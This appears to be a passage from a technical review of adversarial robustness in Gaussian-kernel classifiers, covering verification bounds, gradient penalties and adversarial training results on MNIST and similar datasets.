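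These guarantees are much stronger than the 2017 ones. For two-thirds of the images, the proof covers every change of up to 0.07 per pixel. That includes every change with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.07, which is more than the 2017 average of 0.058, and many changes with lengths of up to 1.96. The two classifiers differ in their training and probably in their kernel width, so this comparison does not show exactly how loose the 2017 bound was. But it suggests that the low 2017 average is due more to the method of proof than to Gaussian-kernel classifiers themselves.

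Some of the remaining looseness comes from having ten classes. The SVM consists of 45 two-class SVMs, one for each pair of digits, and the digit with the most votes wins. If the tool can't determine which digit a two-class SVM will pick, it has to count a possible vote for both. Another digit may then appear able to win even though no single image would give it all those votes. Ranzato and Zanella show that this can happen even when the tool computes the exact set of possible outcomes for every two-class SVM.

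Ranzato and Zanella also compared SAVer's results with those of DeepPoly, a verification tool for neural networks, on the first 100 MNIST test images. At a budget of 0.03, SAVer proved robustness for all the images it checked with the Gaussian-kernel SVM and for 96.7% with a polynomial one. DeepPoly proved it for about 80% with an adversarially trained network and 10% with an ordinarily trained one, though they read these two figures off published charts. The networks may be more robust than these percentages suggest, because DeepPoly can also fail to find a proof where one exists.

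SAVer proved robustness for fewer images when the SVM had more training data. Ranzato and Zanella attribute this to overfitting, but approximation error may also explain it, because more training data means more support vectors, and each one adds some error to the proof.

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports only one known verification method for SVMs.

### When only a few features change

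An attacker may be able to alter only a few features but change each a lot, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign. *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) proves how many features an attacker must change. A Gaussian-process classifier treats the score function as uncertain and reports a probability for each class. With a Gaussian kernel, its average score is still a weighted sum of similarities. The proof uses only this average, so it could also apply to other Gaussian-kernel classifiers.

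Their guarantee holds for every possible input, whereas a certified radius covers only the region around one input. But it rules out only confident errors, where the attacker has to raise the score from the 5th percentile of the training scores to the 95th, or lower it by the same amount. It does not protect inputs that start near the boundary.

The proof starts with changes to a single feature. The Gaussian kernel is a product with one factor per feature, so the effect of changing one feature can be separated out, leaving a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels over the other features. Smith and colleagues bound the peak of this sum by evaluating it on a grid and allowing for a higher value between the grid points. This limits how much changing that feature could raise the score from any starting point. They then add up these limits, largest first, until the total reaches the required rise.

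For one classifier trained on credit applications, a confident error required a rise of 2.13. The most influential feature could contribute at most 1.88, and the top two together at most 3.68. An attacker therefore has to change at least two features, although two may not be enough.

The next table compares the best guarantees for Gaussian processes with those for logistic regression, a linear classifier.

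| Data | Features | Gaussian process | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 5, low resolution | 43 | at least 3 | at least 2 |
| Credit applications | 14 | at least 3 | at least 1 |
| Banknotes | 4 | at least 2 | at least 1 |
| Spam | 57 | at least 1 | at least 1 |

The guarantee for spam is trivial, since any attack has to change at least one feature. On full-resolution images of the digits 0 and 1, using 475 pixels, the results depended heavily on the kernel width. With σ = 10, the classifier made no errors on the test images, and an attacker provably had to change at least 76 pixels. With σ = 2.15, accuracy was 90.5% and the guarantee fell to 15 pixels. In a separate test with σ = 4, the guarantee was only 3 pixels, and an attack succeeded with 5. The smallest successful attack on that classifier therefore changes 3, 4 or 5 pixels, a much narrower range than in the 2017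 results.

The bound gets looser as the number of training points grows, so Smith and colleagues often replaced the training data with a handful of artificial points. On the credit data, two artificial points gave a guarantee of two features. With ten points, the limit for a single feature rose to 70.8, although a confident error required only 1.33. That limit is far too high to be informative, but the conclusion that changing one feature could be enough was right. Smith and colleagues searched five million pairs of inputs and found that changing one feature was enough to cause a confident error.

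Smith and colleagues extended the method to the Laplace kernel by approximating it with a sum of seven Gaussian kernels. On small digit images, the proof showed that an attacker would have to change at least two pixels to fool the Gaussian version, but it gave no useful guarantee for the Laplace one. They suspect the main reason is the Laplace version's steeper score, although the approximation also loosens the bound. However, when Yadav and colleagues attacked both kinds of classifier, the Laplace ones were often at least as robust as the Gaussian ones, so the lack of a useful guarantee doesn't necessarily mean that Laplace classifiers are easier to fool.

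### Splitting the region into smaller pieces

Most of these bounds become tighter when they cover a smaller region. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, use this to get as close as they like to the exact minimum probability of the predicted class in a region around an input. They compute a lower limit on this minimum, then evaluate the classifier at a point in the region to get an upper limit. If the two limits are too far apart, they split the region in half and repeat the calculation on each part. They prove that this reaches any chosen precision in a finite number of steps, and stopping early still gives a valid guarantee.

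In the image example, bounding each similarity separately fails beyond a radius of 0.5 if it has to cover the whole region at once. If the region were split into small enough pieces, it would succeed almost up to the true distance of 0.85. The method also works for several classes and accounts for the Gaussian process's uncertainty, which Smith and colleagues' method does not.

The number of pieces limits this method. An earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2019), reports that the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the number of features an attacker can change. Splitting each of ten features in half gives 1,024 pieces, while splitting each of 784 pixels gives about 10²³⁶. Patanè and colleagues therefore used two or three classes and analysed selected features in their tests on digits and clothing. Their method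 could determine the true distance for a classifier with a few features, but probably not for one that uses every pixel of an MNIST image.

### Other bounds since 2017

Cranko and colleagues showed how to estimate the steepest slope of a Gaussian-kernel function from randomly chosen points. Halving the error takes about four times as many points, and the estimate is correct only with high probability. It is also a single figure for the whole function, so it has the same weakness as dividing by 1.21 in the line example.

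Classifiers with a small number of centres allow simpler formulas. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024) studies networks that compare an input with learned prototypes. With Gaussian units, any change that alters the decision must have a length of at least

−β/3 + √(β²/9 + m),

where β is the distance from the input to the farthest prototype and m is a quantity that acts like a margin. When β is large, this is roughly 3m/(2β), so one very distant prototype can weaken the guarantee even if it has almost no effect on the decision.

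*Robustness bounds on the successful adversarial examples in probabilistic models* (2024) gives an upper bound on the probability that an attack on a Gaussian-process classifier succeeds. Under certain conditions, the bound for a whole dataset depends on the two most similar training examples with different labels. This fits Han and Rubinstein's finding that SVMs are easier to attack when support vectors of different classes are close together.

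None of this work seems to have recomputed the certified radii for the 2017 classifiers, so their reported range is still 0.058 to 1.91. Yadav and colleagues consider certifying kernel machines difficult because the decision boundary is not convex. They estimated the smallest harmful change by using binary search to find the smallest budget at which an attack succeeded. Their distances are therefore upper limits, and the true distances may be smaller by an unknown amount.

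## Does training against large gradients make them more robust?

If steep scores make a Gaussian-kernel classifier easy to fool, training that penalises steepness should make it harder to fool. Hein and Andriushchenko tried this alongside their 2017 theorem, and several groups have developed related training methods. Most of these methods improved robustness in their developers' own tests. Whether smaller gradients caused the improvement is less clear, because few of the tests changed only the gradients.

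### The cross-Lipschitz penalty

Hein and Andriushchenko replaced the usual penalty on the RKHS norm with a penalty on the gradients themselves. For K classes and n training points it is

Ω(f) = (1/(nK²)) Σᵢ Σₗ Σₘ ‖∇fₗ(xᵢ) − ∇fₘ(xᵢ)‖².

They call this the cross-Lipschitz penalty, after the Lipschitz constant, a limit on a function's steepness. The penalty compares the gradients of different classes' scores because only the differences between scores affect the decision. Adding the same function to every class's score leaves the decisions, the cross-entropy loss and the penalty unchanged. The RKHS norm also penalises higher-order derivatives such as curvature, which they consider irrelevant to robustness.

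Training a kernel method with this penalty is still a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The gradient at a training point xᵢ is a weighted sum of kernel gradients, so it is linear in the weights and its squared length is convex in them. The cross-entropy loss is also convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. This argument does not apply to neural networks, because their gradients contain products of weights from different layers.

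The penalty measures the slope only at the training points. In the earlier example with training points at 1 and −1 and scores of exactly +1 and −1, the squared slope at those points is 0.98 for a kernel of width 10 and practically zero for one of width 0.25, yet the narrow kernel's maximum slope is more than twice the wide one's. The penalty therefore favours functions that are flat around the data, even if they are steep in between. This fits the two researchers' description of an ideal robust classifier, but their experiment therefore tests the benefit of local flatness, not of a low maximum slope.

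### Error and attack size in 2017

Hein and Andriushchenko trained three Gaussian-kernel classifiers on MNIST. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the change that their attack needed.

| Penalty | Test error | Average attack size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23% | 2.39 |
| RKHS norm | 1.48% | 1.91 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 1.44% | 3.12 |

All three classifiers, even the "K-SVM" with the RKHS penalty, use the cross-entropy loss, so a difference in loss cannot explain the results. The cross-Lipschitz classifier made only four fewer errors on the 10,000 test images than the one with the RKHS penalty, but the attack needed 63% larger changes to fool it.

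The usual penalty reduced the error by a third, but it also reduced the average attack size by 20%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small RKHS norm makes these classifiers robust. However, the classifier without a penalty is an awkward baseline, because nothing limits its weights and the result depends on when the optimiser stops.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. Hein and Andriushchenko chose the kernel width separately for each classifier from four candidates, so the width may explain part of the difference. The attack also relies on gradients and can fail where a classifier is flat, so the true distance to an error may be well below 3.12 for the cross-Lipschitz classifier. That classifier had smaller certified radii than the one with the RKHS penalty, but those bounds are too loose to show which is more robust.

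They also illustrate the attack on a single image of the digit 1. A change of length 1.2 made the ordinary Gaussian-kernel classifier, which uses the RKHS penalty, read it as a 7. A change of the same length fooled a neural network trained with weight decay, the standard penalty on a network's weights, so the kernel classifier was no more robust in this example. The cross-Lipschitz kernel classifier withstood changes up to length 3.5. It then read the image as an 8, which was arguably right, since the image by then looked like something between a 1 and an 8.

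The penalty also helped neural networks with one hidden layer, so its benefit on digits is not specific to the Gaussian kernel. On the same digit, it raised the change needed to cause a misclassification to 2.6, and across MNIST it improved robustness without a notable loss of accuracy. Results on CIFAR-10 photographs were mixed.

### The usual penalty as a defence

For a linear SVM, the usual penalty already amounts to training against an adversary, as Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved in 2009. Ginodi (2010), in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, a master's thesis, sets out their result. Minimising

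λ‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

is equivalent to minimising the hinge loss alone after an adversary has moved the training points to make it as large as possible. The adversary can move any of the points, but the lengths of all the moves may add up to at most λ.

Moving a point a distance c can lower its score by at most c‖w‖, so it can raise the hinge loss by at most that much. Since the distances add up to at most λ, all the moves together can raise the total loss by at most λ‖w‖. The adversary can reach this bound by moving a single point the full distance λ, if that point is misclassified or inside the margin. Such a point always exists when no linear classifier separates the classes. For example, with ‖w‖ = 2 and λ = 0.3, the adversary can add 0.6 to the total loss.

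This adversary is weaker than the one in a typical attack, who can change every test input by up to ε. With 1,000 training points sharing a budget of 0.3, each point could move by an average of 0.0003.

The result has a further limitation when the SVM uses a kernel. The SVM is then a linear classifier in the kernel's function space, often called its feature space, so the adversary moves points in that space instead of changing the inputs. By the formula for d(x, y) given earlier, an input change of length c moves the corresponding point in feature space by √(2 − 2exp(−γc²)). Protection against every feature-space change of that length therefore protects against every input change of length c.

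Robustness to input changes does not guarantee robustness to feature-space changes, because most points in feature space do not correspond to any input. For example, in a classifier with σ = 1 and weights of +1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −1, an input change of 0.5 can lower the score at x = 1 by up to 0.31. An adversary who can make any feature-space change as large as the one this input change produces can lower the score by up to 0.64.

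The gap grows with the number of training points. Suppose 100 training points, half from each class, are many kernel widths apart. Their feature vectors are almost at right angles to one another, and no linear boundary through the origin can be more than about 0.1 from all of them. That distance corresponds to an input change of only 0.1σ, although the decision boundary may be many kernel widths from every training point. Yadav and colleagues call this approach "often over-conservative".

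### Training against noise

Ginodi proposed another method, GURU, which replaces each training point with a cloud of Gaussian noise and minimises the average hinge loss over the cloud. An adversary chooses the cloud's shape, subject to a limit on its total variance. For a linear classifier, only noise along the weight vector w changes the score, so the adversary puts all the noise in that direction. But the adversary cannot choose the sign of the noise, so some noisy digits become clearer while others start to look like the opposite class.

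Noise with standard deviation τ along w changes the score by a random amount with standard deviation s = τ‖w‖. Averaging the hinge loss over this noise smooths it. With s = 0.5, a training point exactly on the margin has an average loss of 0.20 instead of 0, because the noise pushes it inside the margin half the time. A point with twice that score has an average loss of 0.004. Because s grows with ‖w‖, the method needs no separate penalty on ‖w‖.

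Adding independent noise of standard deviation τ to every feature gives exactly the same loss, although the noise is √d times as long. The same factor of √d separates random noise from chosen changes.

Ginodi compared linear versions of GURU and the SVM on three pairs of handwritten digits from USPS. On clean images, their accuracies differed by at most 0.3 percentage points, or two of the 700 test images. When Ginodi added uniform random noise to the validation and test images, GURU did significantly better than the SVM. The thesis also extends GURU to kernels, but this comparison used linear classifiers and random noise, so it provides little evidence about attacks on Gaussian-kernel classifiers.

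Training on noise is closely related to penalising gradients. Small independent noise e, with standard deviation τ in every feature, moves the score by a random amount with standard deviation τ‖∇f(x)‖, as explained earlier. With squared error, and ignoring curvature, the average loss is therefore

E(y − f(x + e))² ≈ (y − f(x))² + τ²‖∇f(x)‖².

With τ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 2, the noise adds 0.04 to the loss. So even noise generated independently of the classifier can push training toward a smaller gradient in the direction an attacker would use.

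### Limiting the slope everywhere

Cranko and colleagues developed a method that limits the slope at every input. They also proved a counterpart of the 2009 result for changes to the inputs themselves. If an adversary can move the data by an average distance of r, the average loss can rise by at most r times the steepest slope of the loss. If the loss is convex in the input, the largest possible rise is exactly that amount. The loss of a Gaussian-kernel classifier is generally not convex in the input, so the result gives only an upper limit there.

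They limit the slope using the fact that each partial derivative of a Gaussian-kernel score is also in the RKHS. For 784 pixels, the inner products between these derivatives form a 784 by 784 matrix, whose largest eigenvalue bounds the squared length of the gradient at any input. They require an estimate of this eigenvalue to stay below L², a constraint that keeps the training problem convex. During training, they repeatedly search for the input where the current score is steepest and add it to the points used for the estimate.

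They compared the resulting classifiers with Parseval networks, neural networks whose weight matrices are constrained to limit the network's slope. They tested both on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, using attacks with maximum ℓ2 norms from 1 to 6 and maximum ℓ∞ norms from 0.1 to 0.6. The Gaussian-kernel classifiers were more accurate under attack on all three datasets. For CIFAR-10, however, the classifiers received 512 features computed by another neural network, and the attacks changed those features instead of the pixels.

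Cranko and colleagues used an attack that compares the correct class with its strongest rival, which avoids the weakness of cross-entropy attacks on kernel machines described earlier. They also checked for gradient masking. Attacks succeeded more often with larger budgets, ten steps worked much better than one, and random sampling was much weaker. With an ℓ2 budget of 8, the attack turned each of ten MNIST images into every other digit, and the altered images looked like those digits to a person.

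Some doubt remains because they used a kernel width of 2 for ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, and most of Han and Rubinstein's gradient attacks failed at that width. If the two groups scaled their pixels in the same way, the attacks could have missed some smaller changes that would fool the slope-limited classifiers.

More basically, the comparison included no ordinary Gaussian-kernel classifier, so it cannot show how much the slope limit contributed. Cranko and colleagues also set a loose limit for ℓ2 attacks, L = 100. A slope of 100 can erase a lead of 1 within a distance of 0.01, so the limit alone guarantees very little at budgets of 1 to 6.

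### Adversarial training in feature space

Ideally, adversarial training would use the worst change within the budget to each training input, but with a Gaussian kernel, finding that change exactly is generally intractable. Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, avoid the search by letting the adversary move each point in feature space. The worst such change lowers the score by ε′‖f‖, where ε′ = √(2 − 2exp(−γε²)), so the loss for each training point becomes

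max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + ε′‖f‖).

They used random features to speed up training and tested the method on pairs of classes. The next table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. The gradient-step attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and ZOO estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs.

| Attack | Cars and trucks: ordinary | Cars and trucks: adversarial training | 0s and 4s: ordinary | 0s and 4s: adversarial training |
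|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 75.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| One gradient step | 65.1 | 74.7 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| Ten gradient steps | 63.3 | 66.4 | 97.8 | 99.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 47.3 | 51.8 | 89.4 | 95.5 |
| ZOO | 52.8 | 54.9 | 91.9 | 95.3 |

Adversarial training hardly affected accuracy on clean images or running time, which was about 19 minutes for the car and truck photographs compared with 18 for ordinary training. On those photographs, it raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points against a single-step attack but by only 3.1 against a ten-step attack. The adversarially trained classifier did little better than guessing against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

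For an SVM, this kind of training is equivalent to using a larger norm penalty. If the trained function f has norm r, the new loss penalises any training point with a margin below 1 + ε′r, instead of below 1. Dividing f and b by 1 + ε′r restores the usual margin without changing any decision, and the result is the solution of an ordinary SVM with a larger norm penalty. So if both methods reach their exact optimum, an ordinary SVM can produce any decisions that adversarial training in feature space can. Wu and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, so a comparison with more strongly penalised SVMs would show whether their method adds anything in practice.

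Their gains suggest that a larger norm penalty can help, but in the 2017 experiment the classifier with a norm penalty was easier to fool than the one without. The two studies used different losses, data and penalty strengths, so both results could be right.

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, apply the same idea to squared error. If the adversary can move each point by up to δ in feature space, the worst loss is

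(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)².

Expanding the square gives the usual squared error, a penalty on the norm, and a term proportional to the absolute error. The last term distinguishes this method from kernel ridge regression with a larger penalty. The method runs ridge regression several times, each time giving more weight to points with small errors. With a Gaussian kernel, δ = 0.1 covers input changes of up to about 0.1σ.

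They tested robustness on a regression task, predicting the age of abalone (a shellfish) from physical measurements. The table gives R², the share of the variation in age that the predictions explain. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average age.

| Training | No attack | ℓ2 attack, 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
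| Feature-space, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature-space, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input-space, ℓ2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input-space, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The smaller δ improved robustness and barely lowered the clean R², while the larger one lowered it by a third but gave better results under the strongest attack. Training directly against input changes left the models almost as fragile as ordinary ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. Because the input-space models are a weak baseline, the result doesn't show that feature-space training is better in principle.

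### Adversarial training with a gradient penalty

Yadav and colleagues train against changes to the inputs themselves, using the gradient to approximate the worst one. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the score can change by about ε‖∇f‖₁, where ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The logistic loss changes at most as fast as the score, so for two classes they minimise

Σ [log(1 + exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ))) + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁] + (λ/2)‖f‖².

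This problem is convex, but its penalty often overstates how much altering the input can raise the loss. At a correct score of 3, the logistic loss changes only 0.05 times as fast as the score, so the penalty is about 21 times the increase in loss the same approximation predicts. The approximation also ignores how the gradient changes between the original and altered inputs, so it gives no guarantee at larger budgets.

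The best solution now combines a weighted sum of kernels with the kernels' derivatives, which let training adjust the slope at a training point without changing the score there. In the two-point classifier with σ = 1, the slope at x = 1 is 0.27. Adding −0.27(x − 1)k(x, 1) to the score makes that slope zero and leaves the score there unchanged. Hein and Andriushchenko used only the ordinary weighted sum, so they searched a smaller family of functions.

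The extra terms require much more computation. With ten classes and 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, ordinary kernel logistic regression has 600,000 weights, while the full solution with derivatives would have 471 million. Yadav and colleagues show that about 48 million are enough, but the reduced form makes the problem non-convex, so their algorithm has to stop regularly and convert the current solution back to the reduced form. The table gives approximate training times in seconds on FashionMNIST.

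| Model | Two classes: ordinary | Two classes: adversarial | Ten classes: ordinary | Ten classes: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 40 | 300 | 300 | 900 |
| LeNet | 40 | 120 | 240 | 720 |
| Kernel logistic regression | 5 | 900 | 30 | 86,000 |

With ten classes, adversarial training took three times as long as ordinary training for the networks. For kernel logistic regression, it took almost 2,900 times as long, about 24 hours instead of half a minute.

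Adversarial training made Gaussian kernel logistic regression more robust, though the gains are shown mainly in charts. In tests that searched for the smallest harmful changes, the adversarially trained model was the most robust on FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST. It also had the lowest clean accuracy of all the models on FashionMNIST.

These results are the most direct support for the gradient explanation among exact kernel machines since 2017, but the models differed in more than the gradient penalty. For ten classes, Yadav and colleagues chose the kernel width of the adversarially trained model partly for its robustness, whereas they chose the ordinary models for clean accuracy alone. They also stopped after ten passes through the data, and stopping early may increase robustness and reduce clean accuracy. A fairer control would run the same algorithm with ε = 0, which turns it into ordinary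 kernel logistic regression, with the same width, norm penalty and number of passes.
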